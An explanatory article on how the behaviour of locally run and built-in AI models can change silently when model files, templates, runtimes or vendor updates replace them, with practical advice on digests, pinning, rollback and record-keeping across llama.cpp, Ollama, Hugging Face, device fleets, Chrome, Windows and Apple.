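# Updating local AI systems by replacing model files: versions, integrity checks and unnoticed changes in behaviour

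## What a local AI installation is made of

A local AI system runs its model on hardware that the user or organisation holds, rather than on a provider's servers. The model's behaviour depends largely on its weights, the numbers set during training. The weights are stored in a model file, separate from the program that loads them, so whoever maintains the machine can change the model by replacing that file.

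An office might use a local AI program to summarise contracts and draft letters. One night a scheduled job copies a newer model over the old file, under the same name, and restarts the program. In the morning the window looks the same and the "About" box gives the same version number, but the summaries now come from different weights. They may be better, but they may also leave out the notice period, and nobody in the office has a reason to check.

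The office is invented, but common software allows this. One example is the server program of llama.cpp, a widely used open-source runtime (a program that loads a model file and produces output from it). According to Debian's *llama-server* manual, one option gives the path of the model file, another sets the model name that the server reports to other programs, and a third prints the version and build of the server itself. If the administrator changes the file's contents but keeps the path and the name, the version and build also stay the same.

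### The path of a request

The application is the program with the window and buttons, where a member of staff types a question. It adds the earlier conversation and sometimes a document such as a contract, then passes everything on as a list of messages, each with the role of system, user or assistant. Its code is stored in ordinary program files. A new version of the application can change which text reaches the model and how the answer is processed before the user sees it.

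The system message usually comes first and holds the system prompt, which gives standing instructions such as "answer in two sentences and cite the clause". The application may store this text in its settings, or the runtime may read it from a separate file. Debian's *llama-cli* manual lists the second option for llama.cpp's command-line program. Editing that file changes the length, tone or limits of the answers without changing the model. According to the manual, the system prompt applies only if the chat template allows for one, so the same instructions can have a different effect after a model change.

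The chat template is a small program that turns the list of messages into the text the model reads. A chat model, like any language model, only continues a sequence, so the template puts markers around each message to show who is speaking. It often adds another marker at the end to open the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models that share the same base, Mistral-7B. One marks the user's messages with a pair of bracketed tags and the other with role names, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Raschka's *why prompt templates matter* points out that even a duplicated start marker can change behaviour, although the prompt looks almost identical.

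In GGUF, the single-file model format used by llama.cpp and the tools built on it, the chat template is stored in the same file as the weights. llama.cpp uses that template unless the user supplies another, so a new model file normally brings a new template. Templates are programs, and some are long. The one for Google's Gemma 4 runs to about 250 lines, according to *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, a May 2026 article by NobodyWho, the developers of a library for local models. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted 3,130 distinct templates in the 1.8 million GGUF files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in April 2026, and showed that an attacker can hide instructions in a template.

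Next the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words and markers) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A GGUF file lists that vocabulary and gives the numbers of special tokens, such as the one that ends an answer. The weights operate only on these numbers, so using another model's vocabulary would give them the wrong sequence. If the file gives the wrong end token, the runtime does not stop where the answer should end. The format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, warns that a runtime's own tokenizer code may be less accurate than the model's original tokenizer. A runtime update can therefore change the sequence of tokens even when the model file is unchanged.

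The runtime, which does the model's arithmetic, is stored in its own program files, and its default settings affect the output. One such setting is the context size, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. By default, llama.cpp reads the context size from the model file, whereas Ollama, a popular tool for downloading and running local models, uses 2,048 tokens, according to its *Modelfile Reference*. A long contract may therefore fit within llama.cpp's default context but not Ollama's.

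The model file contains the weights, the main numbers the system uses to compute its output. New weights can change anything in that output, including facts, style, refusals and skill in a particular language, and nobody can identify these changes by reading the weights themselves.

Some installations add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises one particular base model, for example in a firm's house style. The adapter usually has its own file, and llama.cpp loads it through a separate option. Replacing the base model but keeping the old adapter can cause problems. *Importing a model*, an older Ollama guide, tells users to use the same base model they trained the adapter from, "otherwise you will get erratic results". The GGUF specification still includes a to-do note about which metadata would tie an adapter to its exact base model "so that it can't be misapplied".

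The last step is sampling. The model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the runtime chooses one according to the sampling settings. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely and the answers more varied. Min-p removes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. In Ollama's example, min-p is 0.05 and the most likely token has a probability of 0.9, so tokens below 0.045 are removed. llama.cpp sets min-p to 0.05 by default and Ollama sets it to 0, so the same model file can give somewhat different answers in the two tools.

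These settings used to come only from the user or the program. Since a change to llama.cpp in November 2025 (Teo, 2025), they can also come from the model file. The user's own settings take priority, then the values in the file, then the program's defaults. The script that converts models to GGUF automatically copies the publisher's recommended values if it finds them. Suppose the office never set a temperature. With the old file, the server used its default of 0.80. If the new file contains 0.6, the server uses 0.6, even though no one has edited a configuration. Publishers on Hugging Face can get a similar result by putting a small settings file next to the model, as llama.cpp's *preset.md* explains, but this only affects users who have llama.cpp fetch the model from there.

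In *The On-Device LLM Problem Nobody Talks About*, Pan recommends that developers give the weights, adapter, prompt template, tokenizer and runtime a single version number and test them together. Pan writes that an adapter for version N may produce wrong answers on version N+1 without any crash. The article offers no measurements, but the point follows from how the parts depend on one another.

### Why new weights need no new code

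A GGUF file has three parts:

- The header is a few bytes long. It contains the letters "GGUF", the version of the format (currently 3), and the number of tensors and metadata entries that follow. A tensor is an array of numbers, and a model's weights are a collection of them.
- The metadata is a list of named entries. They include the architecture (the general design of the network, such as "llama"), the number of layers, the context length, the vocabulary and the chat template.
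- The tensor data takes up nearly all of the file. An index in front of it gives each tensor's name, dimensions, number type and position.

To load a model, the runtime checks the header, reads the name of the architecture and selects the matching code. It gets the number and width of the layers from the metadata, then finds the weights for each layer by name. The same code runs any two models with the same architecture, even if they differ in size and in every weight, as the format's designers intended. Earlier formats from the same project did not record the architecture, and adding any new setting broke existing files.

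The model file does not contain the sequence of operations that turns tokens into probabilities, though ggml lists this as a possible future extension. For now, a new architecture needs new code. According to llama.cpp's guide, contributors add support by converting the model, defining the architecture and its tensors in the source files, and writing the sequence of operations. Users of an older build have to update the program before they can run such a model. Ollama has a line that states the minimum program version a model requires.

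Other gaps are harder to notice. Many assistants can use tools, for instance to search a calendar, and the model calls a tool by writing a request in a set format. NobodyWho shows that Qwen3 writes these requests as JSON, a common data format, while its successor Qwen3.5 uses nested tags. GGUF has no field that describes the format, so each runtime needs its own code to handle it. If an office switches from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 but keeps an old runtime, the assistant may still chat normally but no longer book meetings. New kinds of tokenizer also require a program update, as do template features that the runtime's template interpreter lacks. Models that accept images or sound generally need a second GGUF file, often of about a gigabyte.

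### One file or several

Developers usually publish a model first as a repository, a folder of files. The weights are typically in the safetensors format, which stores tensors as plain data. Copes notes in *Safetensors and GGUF* that publishers often split large models across several such files. The configuration, tokenizer and recommended sampling settings are in separate files. llama.cpp's conversion script combines all of these into one GGUF file.

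When updating the weights in a repository, someone can forget the tokenizer or the template and end up with parts from two versions. GGUF prevents this mistake by delivering the parts together, but an administrator who believes they are changing only the weights may also be changing the template, the end token and the temperature. Ollama falls between the two forms, storing the weights as one file and describing the rest in a recipe called the Modelfile, which can set the template, the system prompt and the sampling settings.

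The people who make the GGUF are often not the people who trained the model. Fogel and colleagues observe that the original developers typically release full-precision weights, and that users rely heavily on volunteers for the smaller files they run.

### Quantisation

Those smaller files come from quantisation, which means storing weights with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory, at some cost in fidelity. A simple scheme, Q4_0, shows how it works. It divides the weights into blocks of 32. Each block has one shared scale, and each weight becomes a whole-number code from 0 to 15. To recover a weight, the runtime computes

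weight = scale × (code − 8).

Suppose a block's scale is 0.1. A weight of 0.234 is then 2.34 steps from zero, which rounds to 2. The code is therefore 10, and the runtime recovers 0.2. A weight of −0.37 becomes −0.4. A weight of 0.04 becomes 0 and has no further influence.

According to the programming documentation page *Module quant_std* on docs.rs, such a block takes 18 bytes, with two for the scale and sixteen for the codes. At 16 bits per weight, the same block would take 64 bytes. A model with eight billion weights would therefore take 4.5 gigabytes instead of 16. An eight-bit scheme, Q8_0, needs 34 bytes per block and rounds much more finely.

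These files may all have the same model name even though their weights differ. According to llama.cpp's notes on its *quantize* tool, quantization may reduce accuracy somewhat. Experiments are needed to measure how much this changes the answers.

### Names, digests and signatures

A model's name may not identify the exact file on the machine, though an administrator will probably check it first. A tag is a readable name, such as "latest", that a publisher can later point at a different file. The version in a GGUF file name is not much more reliable. Under the format's naming convention, a missing version number is read as v1.0, so two quite different files can both count as v1.0.

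A digest is a short value that a cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, computes from a file's bytes. Changing even one byte changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. In an example from Ollama's documentation, the tag "llama3.2:latest" leads to a file named after its SHA-256 digest. Pinning means fixing an installation to one exact digest or revision, so that it changes only when someone decides to change it.

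A signature is cryptographic evidence that the holder of a key or identity approved a particular digest. Provenance is a record of where a model file came from, who made it and what they made it from. GGUF has optional fields for provenance, including the author, the source address and the parent models. These fields are plain text, and whoever makes the file can write anything in them.

These tools bear on three separate questions about a new model file:

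- Are these the intended bytes? A digest answers this, provided that the administrator got the expected value from somewhere trustworthy.
- Who approved them? This takes a signature, and some reason to trust the signer.
- How does the system now behave? Someone has to run it and look at the output.

A model file's digest does not show whether the model's answers have changed. Correcting a misspelt author in the metadata changes the digest but has no effect on the answers. The answers can also change while the digest stays the same, if someone adds an adapter or updates the runtime. In an office that uses a local model to summarise contracts, the administrator may find that a new file's digest matches and its signature is valid. To find out whether the summaries still include the notice period, they have to run some old contracts through the new model and read the results.

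## How model files are replaced in open tools and device fleets

A new model takes effect when a person or program puts its file where the runtime looks for weights and the runtime loads it. With open tools such as llama.cpp and Ollama, the administrator chooses how the file gets there, whereas Chrome, Windows and Apple's systems update their built-in models through their own services. The administrator's choice affects what triggers an update, what record remains and how easy it is to restore the old model.

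### Copying a file by hand

The simplest way to replace a model file is to copy the new file over the old one and restart the server. The model stays the same until a person or a scheduled job does this. The only traces of the replacement are the file's size and modification time, unless the administrator puts a version in the file name or keeps notes.

Copying a model file of several gigabytes takes a while, and a server that starts during the copy opens an incomplete file. The usual remedy is to copy the new file into the same folder under a temporary name, check its digest and then rename it. On Linux and macOS this rename is atomic, so a program opening the path gets either the complete old file or the complete new one.

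To pin the model, the administrator can give each file its own name, such as one that includes the start of its digest, and put that name in the server's start command. The administrator can then update or roll back the model by editing the command. Keeping the old file for rollback requires enough disk space for two models.

### Downloading from a web address

llama.cpp can also fetch the file itself. If the administrator gives it a web address, the program checks that address every time it starts. Debian's *download.cpp*, the downloader's source code in build 8064, has these steps:

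1. The program asks the web server for information about the file. The reply normally includes an ETag, a label that changes when the content at that address changes.
2. It compares this ETag with the one it saved last time. If they match, if the server sends no ETag, or if the request fails, the program keeps the file it has.
3. If the ETag is different, it deletes the old file.
4. It downloads the new file under a temporary name, trying up to three times, and renames it when the download is complete.
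5. It saves the new ETag next to the model.

A publisher can change an office's model by uploading a new file to the same address. The office's machines download it at their next restart, which may happen because of a power cut, without anyone having decided to update. A machine with no connection when it restarts keeps the old model, so two machines with the same start command can run different weights.

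Docker's *Llama.cpp Gets an Upgrade* (2025) describes a downloader that checks the file's Last-Modified date as well as its ETag, and no longer deletes the old file immediately when the server cannot resume downloads. Build 8064 checks only the ETag and always deletes the old file before downloading the new one. The rename still prevents a half-written model from appearing at the final path, but if all three download attempts fail, the machine has no model there.

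The program does not compute a digest of the downloaded bytes. It also resumes an interrupted download without checking that the publisher still offers the same version. If the publisher replaced the file in the meantime, the completed download could combine the beginning of the old file with the end of the new one.

Rolling back to an old model is also awkward. If an administrator puts the old file back at the same path but leaves the new version's saved ETag in place, llama.cpp treats the old file as current and keeps it. If the administrator restores the old ETag as well, the next start deletes the old file and downloads the new one again. Keeping a separate copy of the old model and loading it by its path is safer. The offline option in llama.cpp also pins a model by making the program use the file it already has.

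### Branches and commits on Hugging Face

Hugging Face keeps the history of each repository as a series of commits. Each commit is a saved state of all the files and is identified by a 40-character hash. A branch is a name that points to its latest commit, and the default branch is normally called "main". According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, a download takes the latest version from main unless the user sets the "revision" parameter to a branch, a tag or a commit hash. Only a commit hash fixes the version, because a publisher can move a branch or tag to a different commit.

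The downloaded files go into a cache on the user's machine. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes its three main folders:

- "refs" holds a small text file for each branch or tag, containing the commit hash it pointed to at the last download.
- "snapshots" has one folder for each downloaded commit, with the files under their usual names.
- "blobs" holds the actual contents, each under a name taken from its hash. The entries in "snapshots" are links to these.

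An administrator can look up the installed commit in the file for main. The next download by branch name overwrites that entry, but the older snapshot can stay alongside the new one. To roll back, the administrator gives the runtime the older snapshot's path or requests the old commit by its hash.

A new commit does not always change the weights. In Hugging Face's example, two commits share the same 321-megabyte weights file and differ only in the description page. An administrator can see which files changed by comparing the file names in the "blobs" folder. Those names come from Hugging Face's listing, so the administrator still has to compute a digest to check the bytes on disk.

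When a model is stored in several files, a program could also fetch the settings just before an update and the weights just after it, mixing two versions. To avoid this, Hugging Face's Transformers library tries to find the exact commit early and then uses it in the later steps, according to a forum answer, *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*.

llama.cpp now uses this cache for models it downloads by repository name. In a copy of its newer code on Hugging Face, the program looks up the current commit on main, records it and lists the files at that commit. The option for naming a repository, "-hf", accepts a quantisation but no revision, according to the *llama-server* manual from Debian. Without a stated quantisation it picks the Q4_K_M file, or the first file in the repository if there is no such file. A publisher who removes or renames that file can therefore switch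 users to a different quantisation.

An administrator can pin a version in llama.cpp by using the file's web address with the commit hash in place of "main". A user in the forum thread *Permalink for repositories* found this solution while trying to publish better weights without breaking older releases that expected the old checksum.

The move to the shared cache can disrupt an installation. The newer code moves old downloads only when the machine is online, and only if their recorded digests match the files now on main. If an office has pinned its model by always starting llama.cpp offline, the updated program will no longer look for the model where the old file is stored. If the office goes online to complete the move and main has changed, the program leaves the old file behind, and a normal start would then download the current version. The old file is still on disk, and the administrator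 can load it by its path.

### Tags and layers in Ollama and Docker

Ollama and Docker distribute models through registries. A registry is a server that stores each piece of content, called a blob, under its digest. Each tag has a manifest that lists the digests of the blobs, or layers, that make up the model. To get "llama3.1:8b", the program looks up the tag, reads the manifest and fetches the layers. If the tag later points to a different manifest, the program fetches different content under the same name.

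In Ollama, the command "ollama pull" both installs and updates a model. The hosting company centron explains that it downloads only the layers whose digests differ from the local copy. Ollama stores the weights, chat template and settings as separate layers, so a download of a few kilobytes may change the template without changing the weights. According to the status messages in Ollama's interface documentation, the program then verifies the SHA-256 digests, writes the new manifest and removes unused layers.

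Removing unused layers saves space but deletes the old weights unless another local model uses them. An administrator who may want to roll back can keep the old weights by first copying the model to another name with "ollama cp", a command listed in Ollama's introduction. The second name uses almost no extra space because both names refer to the same blobs. In centron's example, two tags share one ID and occupy 4.7 gigabytes in total.

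centron calls the pull command safe to run on a schedule, because it transfers nothing if the publisher has changed nothing. That is true of bandwidth. For an office that wants stable answers, a nightly pull is a standing permission to change the model.

Choosing a more specific tag than "latest" helps only partly. Reviewers of *Add information on model tagging to import.md*, a proposed change to Ollama's documentation, advised against "latest" because publishers overwrite it whenever they upload without a tag. But a publisher can also upload a new file under "8b". The dependable way to pin a model is to stop pulling it and record its digest. A third-party script, *ollama update*, lets users mark models as pinned and checks the others by comparing the digest of their weights with the registry. This kind of check can miss an update that changes only the template.

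llama.cpp can fetch models from Docker Hub, Docker's public registry. Docker lists the steps: llama.cpp obtains an access token, reads the manifest, finds the GGUF layer and downloads the blob by its digest. Docker also writes that a digest or a tag ensures that everyone uses the same file, and its 2025 article calls tagged models immutable. Only the digest guarantees this, and the default tag is "latest".

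In build 8064, llama.cpp looks up the tag again at each start. Debian's copy of the code checks that the digest in the manifest has the right form, but does not compare it with the downloaded bytes. It names the saved file after the repository and tag, not the digest. It also splits the model's name at the first colon, so it misreads the usual form for requesting a digest, in which "@sha256:" and the digest follow the name. If a colon replaces the "@", the request does contain the digest, but the program still does not check the bytes. It is therefore safer to download the model once, compute its digest and then load the local file each time.

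### The file on disk and the model in memory

Replacing a model file does not by itself replace a model that is already running. The runtime loads the weights when it starts, and any weights on a graphics card are in the card's own memory. According to Debian's manual, llama.cpp memory-maps the rest by default. The operating system treats the file as part of the program's memory and reads pieces of it when the program needs them.

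On Linux, if an updater renames a new file over the old path, a program that already has the old file open keeps using it. The old file loses its name but stays on disk until the program closes it. An administrator who computes the digest of the file at that path gets the new file's value, while users still get answers from the old weights. Overwriting the old file's bytes in place is riskier, because the running program may read a mixture of both versions and produce nonsense or crash.

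Ollama can keep a model in memory between requests. Its API has one call that lists the models on disk and another that lists the running ones. By default, `ollama update` unloads and reloads the models it has updated. With the "defer" option, the new weights load the next time someone uses the model.

The date on a model file may therefore differ from the date the answers changed. If an administrator replaces the file on Monday but the machine doesn't restart until Friday, Monday's replacement causes the complaints that begin on Friday.

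### A device fleet: Mender's voice assistant

An organisation with hundreds of kiosks or vehicles cannot copy files by hand, so it needs a program on each device that installs updates and reverses the ones that fail. Mender's *Edge AI Models* gives a complete example. Mender sells software for updating Linux devices remotely, and the article is part of its documentation. The article includes no figures on how often updates failed or rollbacks worked in a real fleet.

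The device is a small computer running a voice assistant. One model turns speech into text, a Qwen2 language model in llama.cpp writes the answer, and a third model speaks it. Mender updates the parts separately because they change at different rates:

| Part | Typical schedule | Size of an update |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Quarterly | Over 1 GB |
| Speech recognition model | About twice a year | About 140 MB |
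| Language model | About eight times a year | 318–375 MB |
| Voice | Monthly | About 60 MB |
| System prompt | Weekly | About 5 KB |

A fleet on this schedule gets about 60 changes a year to its language model or system prompt. A non-engineer can make the assistant more formal by editing the prompt, without sending out the weights again. But new weights then run with a prompt written for the old ones.

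The models are in a folder with three parts. The services read only from "current". New files go into "staging", and "backup" holds the previous set. An update of the language model goes through these steps:

1. **Validate.** The update script looks for a GGUF file and rejects it if it is smaller than 100 megabytes. This rough check catches only downloads that broke off early. It puts an accepted file in "staging", and the assistant keeps running as before.
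2. **Commit.** The script saves the old model in "backup", stops the two services and moves the new file into "current".
3. **Restart and check.** The script starts the services and waits three seconds. It checks that llama.cpp's server is running, then asks the server's health address for a reply up to five times.
4. **Roll back if necessary.** If the commit fails, Mender calls the script again to restore the old file and restart the services.
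5. **Clean up.** The script deletes the temporary files, whether or not the update worked.

A separate script of about 130 lines updates the prompt. It checks that the new settings file exists, is valid JSON and contains a non-empty prompt. Then it saves the old settings, changes the prompt, restarts the assistant and waits for it to report that it is ready.

The health check matters because a file can arrive intact and still not run. Mender's example is a valid GGUF that crashes llama.cpp at warm-up, perhaps because the context is too large for the available memory. The digest would match, so only loading the model reveals the problem. Mender's published loop has no line that reports failure after the fifth attempt, although the article describes a failed loop as leading to a rollback, so anyone who copies the code would need to add one.

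These checks confirm that the new file is large enough, that the server starts and that it responds at its health address. They don't test whether the model answers as it did before. A kiosk that began giving made-up opening hours after the update would still pass every check, and the server would record the update as successful. The automatic rollback runs only if the update itself fails, so if customers complained a week later, the administrator would have to send out the old model again.

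Each device also sends the central server an inventory report listing its model names, memory, software versions and the state of its services. The operator can use the report to choose which devices to update, for example by sending a new language model only to those with enough memory. Mender also suggests sending a prompt only to devices that report the model the prompt was tuned for.

This selection depends on the reported name, which the inventory script reads from a settings file, not from the model file. In Mender's example, the operator installs an update named "llm-qwen2-q4km-v1" and the device reports "qwen2:0.5b". If a later update replaces the weights but not the settings, the device reports the same name, and a prompt tuned for the old weights may go to devices with the new ones. The device also reports the file's size, but two versions with the same quantisation can be equally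 large. Mender recommends attaching an explicit version to each update, which works if the operator remembers to increase it. Reporting the file's digest as well would be more reliable.

Another fleet system, described in Advantech's *AI Model Management*, ties versions more closely to files. Operators upload each version as an "edition". Once the system has verified the file's hash, nobody can replace its content, though operators can still edit the description. The system then tracks delivery to each device. Depending on how the operator configured the deployment, it may also replace the old file and restart the container, the isolated package in which the model runs. Without a restart, a device may still have the old edition in memory after the new one is on disk.

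### Machines without a network connection

Some hospitals, factories and public bodies keep their machines off the internet, so staff download the model on a connected computer and carry it over on a USB drive. Mender supports this for fleets without changes to the update scripts on the devices. A small open tool, *offgrid llm*, has commands to export a model to a drive and import it on the offline machine, and it keeps a log designed to reveal tampering.

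Without such a tool, an administrator can copy the Hugging Face cache. According to the forum thread *Setting up vLLM in an airgapped environment*, the runtime vLLM can then find a model by its usual repository name if an environment variable puts the Hugging Face software in offline mode. The name resolves to whatever commit is recorded in the copied cache.

The FAT32 format, common on USB drives, cannot hold a file larger than 4 gigabytes, which rules out many models. Neither FAT32 nor the newer exFAT can store the links in the "snapshots" folder, so the administrator can pack the whole cache into an archive on an exFAT drive, or copy just the GGUF file and load it by its path. In both cases it makes sense to compute the digest before and after the transfer.

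An isolated machine is pinned to its model version by default, since no publisher can update it remotely. But the staff member who copies the model to the drive has to record its source, because "latest" on that machine means the latest version on the day of the download. Two sites that received their drives a month apart may have different models under the same name.

### The record an administrator needs

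To reconstruct an installation later, an administrator needs at least the following:

- The name, size and SHA-256 digest of every model file, including adapters, the extra file for images and all parts of a split model.
- The source of each file and the date of the download. For Hugging Face this means the repository and the commit hash, and for a registry the tag and the digests in the manifest.
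- The exact build of the runtime and the full start command. llama.cpp can also take many of its options from environment variables, so the record should include those.
- The system prompt, and any chat template or sampling settings that come from outside the model file.
- The time when someone replaced the file and the time when the process last started.
- The location of a stored copy of the files. A digest identifies a model but cannot bring it back if the publisher has deleted it.

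A start script can collect most of this. If it computes the digests just before launching the runtime, and nobody replaces a file in between, the record describes the files the process loads. For Ollama, the script also has to run whenever a model reloads, because Ollama can reload a model without restarting.

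## Built-in models that browsers and operating systems replace

Chrome, Windows and Apple's operating systems each provide a language model that runs on the user's machine. An office can depend on one without installing any AI software, for example if a browser extension uses Chrome's model to summarise contracts. Google, Microsoft and Apple decide when a new version is ready. Administrators can sometimes refuse the model altogether, but none of the three companies documents a way to pin it to one version, as open tools allow.

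| | Chrome (Gemini Nano) | Windows (Phi Silica) | Apple (system language model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts an update? | Chrome finds a new model when the browser starts | Windows Update installs it automatically | The user installs a new version of the operating system |
| What notice is there? | None to the user | An entry in the update history and a short public page | Release notes for developers |
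| Can someone read the version? | A person can, on an internal page, but a web page cannot | Yes, in the update history | Apps can read the system version and, since iOS 27, the model variant |
| Can it be pinned? | No | No documented way | Only by staying on the same system version |
| Can it be refused? | Yes, but only by giving up the model | Users can block individual apps from using it | Only by postponing the system update |
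| Can it be reversed? | No | No documented way | No documented way |

### How Chrome updates Gemini Nano

Gemini Nano is a small language model from Google that Chrome uses for its own features, including scam detection. Web pages and extensions also use it through programming interfaces in the browser, such as one for summarising text. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025, last revised November 2026) explains how the browser chooses a model. Chrome estimates the speed of the graphics processor, then downloads a variant with either about four billion or about two billion weights. Some machines without a fast graphics processor can run the model on the main processor instead.

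An update has three steps:

1. Chrome checks for a new model when the browser starts. It checks for new adapters every day.
2. It downloads the complete new model in the background, while the old one continues to answer requests.
3. It switches to the new model without a restart, and later requests go to the new weights.

Google always sends the whole model because the weights can differ greatly between versions, and computing and applying the differences could be slow. A new base model also needs new adapters, and Google supplies both, so they should always match.

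Chrome could switch to a new model while someone is summarising a batch of contracts, without telling them. The first ten summaries could then come from the old model and the next ten from the new one. When Ellis (2025) asked how versions work in *Chrome Built-in-AI version control*, Thomas Steiner of Google replied that users "won't know when an update has happened". Steiner added that Google deliberately hides the model version from scripts on web pages, and that nobody can keep using an older model. Users can find the version on an internal Chrome page called "on-device-internals", but they have to know about the page and enable access to it first.

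Chrome also removes the model if free disk space falls below a threshold, if an administrator's policy disables the feature, or if the user has not met other conditions for 30 days. According to Google, this can happen during a session, even while the model is answering a request.

### The dispute over weights.bin

Many people learned that their browser contained a language model from That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, an audit that the computer scientist Alexander Hanff published on 4 May 2026. On 23 April, Hanff had created a new Chrome profile on a Mac for an automated tool that visited websites, and no person ever typed or clicked in the profile. Six days later, the profile contained weights.bin, a 4-gigabyte file that holds the weights of Gemini Nano.

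According to the Mac's log of file changes, Chrome created the model's folder at 16:38 on 24 April and moved the finished file into place about 14 minutes later. Chrome's records listed the same model version as the folder name, 2025.8.8.1141, and showed that the browser had already run the model once. Chrome had not asked for permission at any point.

This seems to conflict with Google's documentation, which says the first download begins when a web page or extension requests the model. One of the websites in the audit could have made such a request, but Hanff found an active setting in the profile called "OnDeviceModelBackgroundDownload", which suggests that Chrome downloaded the model in advance. Chrome's policy text also says the model downloads automatically by default. STIG Viewer's *Google Chrome Current Windows Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2025), a security guide for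 US defence systems, reproduces that text and tells administrators to turn the download off.

Google replied in a statement that Engadget added to its article *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*. The company said it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024 and that the model supports scam detection without sending data to the cloud. It also said that in February 2026 it had begun giving users a switch in Chrome's settings that removes the model and stops further downloads and updates. Engadget's reporter wrote that Hanff seemed to have missed this switch, but Android Authority found that many users still did not have it in May. Hanff also observed that the same rollout setting controlled both the download and the appearance of the on-device AI settings, so users could not refuse the download beforehand.

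Hanff argues that the download breaches European privacy law, and also objects to its environmental impact. Hanff estimates that sending 4 gigabytes to one device emits about 0.06 kilograms of carbon dioxide, or 30,000 tonnes for 500 million devices. The number of devices is a guess, since Google does not publish it. The emissions recur with each new version, because every update is a full download.

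In a follow-up, That Privacy Guy compared two versions of the text beside the switch. The older one included a promise that the models ran "without sending your data to Google servers", which the newer one omits. Hanff sees only three plausible explanations: the promise was false, it was about to become false, or Google's lawyers did not want to defend it. Another possible explanation is that web pages can use the same model and can send the text they handle to any server, including one of Google's. The change of wording alone does not show that Chrome transmits anything.

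### When a deleted model comes back

Hanff cites several reports from Windows users that the file came back after they deleted it. Engadget's reporter deleted the folder on a Mac, and weights.bin returned several minutes later. According to Google's documentation, however, Chrome does not automatically download a model again after removing it.

These accounts probably describe different cases. If a user deletes the file by hand, the feature is still on and the machine still qualifies, so Chrome replaces the file. Chrome itself removes the model when a condition for keeping it is no longer met, for example because the disk is nearly full, and does not download it again until a page or extension requests it. Neither Hanff nor Engadget tested whether a model that Chrome removed for lack of space returns by itself once there is room.

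Using the switch is therefore more reliable than deleting the file, but it can cause confusion. In May 2026, Li reported in *The LLM has suddenly become unavailable* that the model had vanished from Chrome during development work. After three days, Li found that the on-device AI setting was off, but did not remember ever touching it. Steiner suggested that Google might have got the setting's initial state wrong when introducing it. The download began after Li turned the setting on and requested the model from a script.

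Administrators can set a policy that prevents the download and deletes any existing copy. The Edge browser has a policy with the same name and effect, according to Microsoft's *Settings for GenAI local foundational model*. Both policies have only two values, allowed and disallowed, so administrators cannot use them to approve one version and hold back the next.

### Two computers with different builds

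In October 2025 Google (2025) extended Gemini Nano to computers without a suitable graphics processor. The company told developers that the model "remains consistent" with or without such a processor and that they did not need to change their prompts.

Two months later, a developer's test gave a different result. *prefix behavior has changed?* (Die4Ever2005, 2025) describes running the same line of code on a laptop and a desktop, both with beta builds of Chrome 144. The code asked the model to continue an answer that already began with "Hello". The desktop's model continued with " there!", as intended. The laptop's model started again with "Hi there!", which would have produced "HelloHi there!" on the page.

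The laptop ran the model on its main processor and had a build from August 2025. The desktop used its graphics processor and had one from June. The developer suspected that the desktop had failed to update, but its folder number, 2025.8.8.1141, matched that of a new download to Hanff's Mac four months later. It seems more likely that Google was supplying separate builds for the two kinds of processor. The test does not show whether the weights or the way the browser ran them caused the difference. Either way, the developer has the same problem, because a web page cannot read the model version to find out which behaviour to expect.

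### How Windows updates Phi Silica

Phi Silica is Microsoft's small language model for Copilot+ PCs, Windows computers with a dedicated AI processor. Microsoft publishes a page for each update. *KB5096568* (2026), for example, covers version 1.2605.856.0 for computers with Qualcomm processors. Windows Update installs this version automatically. The page lists the update that this version replaces and gives instructions for checking for the new version in the update history in the Settings app.

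An administrator can therefore find out that the component changed and which version is present, whereas Chrome users have to open a hidden page to do so. The pages contain much less about what changed. The May 2026 update "includes improvements". A February update for AMD processors "is a new release", according to Microsoft's *KB5079256* (2026). An administrator can't tell from either phrase whether the weights, settings or surrounding software changed, or whether to expect longer summaries or more refusals.

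The version also depends on the computer. Microsoft's *Release history of AI components* lists three Phi Silica packages for 26 June 2025, two at version 1.2506.707.0 and one at 1.2506.709.0. More recently, Microsoft's *KB5096570* gives version 1.2604.515.0 for AMD computers on Windows 26H1, while the Qualcomm update above is for the older releases 24H2 and 25H2. An office with mixed computers could run several versions even if every machine is up to date.

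Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one*, from August 2026, reports that users of Windows 24H2 and 25H2 have been able to uninstall the image generator since 28 July. Phi Silica is part of Windows and has no uninstall option. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 is finally getting an uninstall button for AI models* had earlier described an uninstall option for Phi Silica in a hidden test feature, but the public update in August did not include it.

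Users can still block individual apps from using local AI models, under "Text and image generation" in the privacy settings. This prevents the app from generating text with a changed model, but it also removes the feature. Postponing Windows updates might delay a new version of Phi Silica, because each new version requires the latest cumulative update of Windows. That would be a poor way to keep the old model, since it would also delay security fixes. Microsoft's update pages don't describe a way to return to the previous version.

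### Apple: a new model with a new system version

Apple includes its language model in the operating system, and other companies' apps can use it through an interface called Foundation Models. The model changes when the user installs certain system updates. According to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, this happened with version 26.4 of iOS, macOS and Apple's other systems in February 2026. Apple announced another new model for version 27 in June. Both times it told developers to test their prompts again.

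Users can choose when to install these updates, but they cannot update the rest of the system without also updating the model. After an office updates its Macs for a security fix, an app that has not itself been updated may summarize contracts differently.

Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* gives developers more detailed advice. They should record their prompts' output from the old model, compare it with the new model's output, and write a new prompt if necessary. The app can then check the system version and choose the right prompt. In Apple's example, users on version 26.4 or later get the new prompt, and those on 26.0 to 26.3 keep the old one.

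Recording the old output is essential because Apple includes the older model only in its beta programme, and a developer who forgets cannot easily check how the app used to respond. Apple also suggests keeping prompts on a server, so that developers can change them quickly, try them on a small group and restore an earlier prompt if something goes wrong, although they cannot roll back Apple's model. Changing a prompt on the server can change an app's answers even when the user has updated neither the app nor the system.

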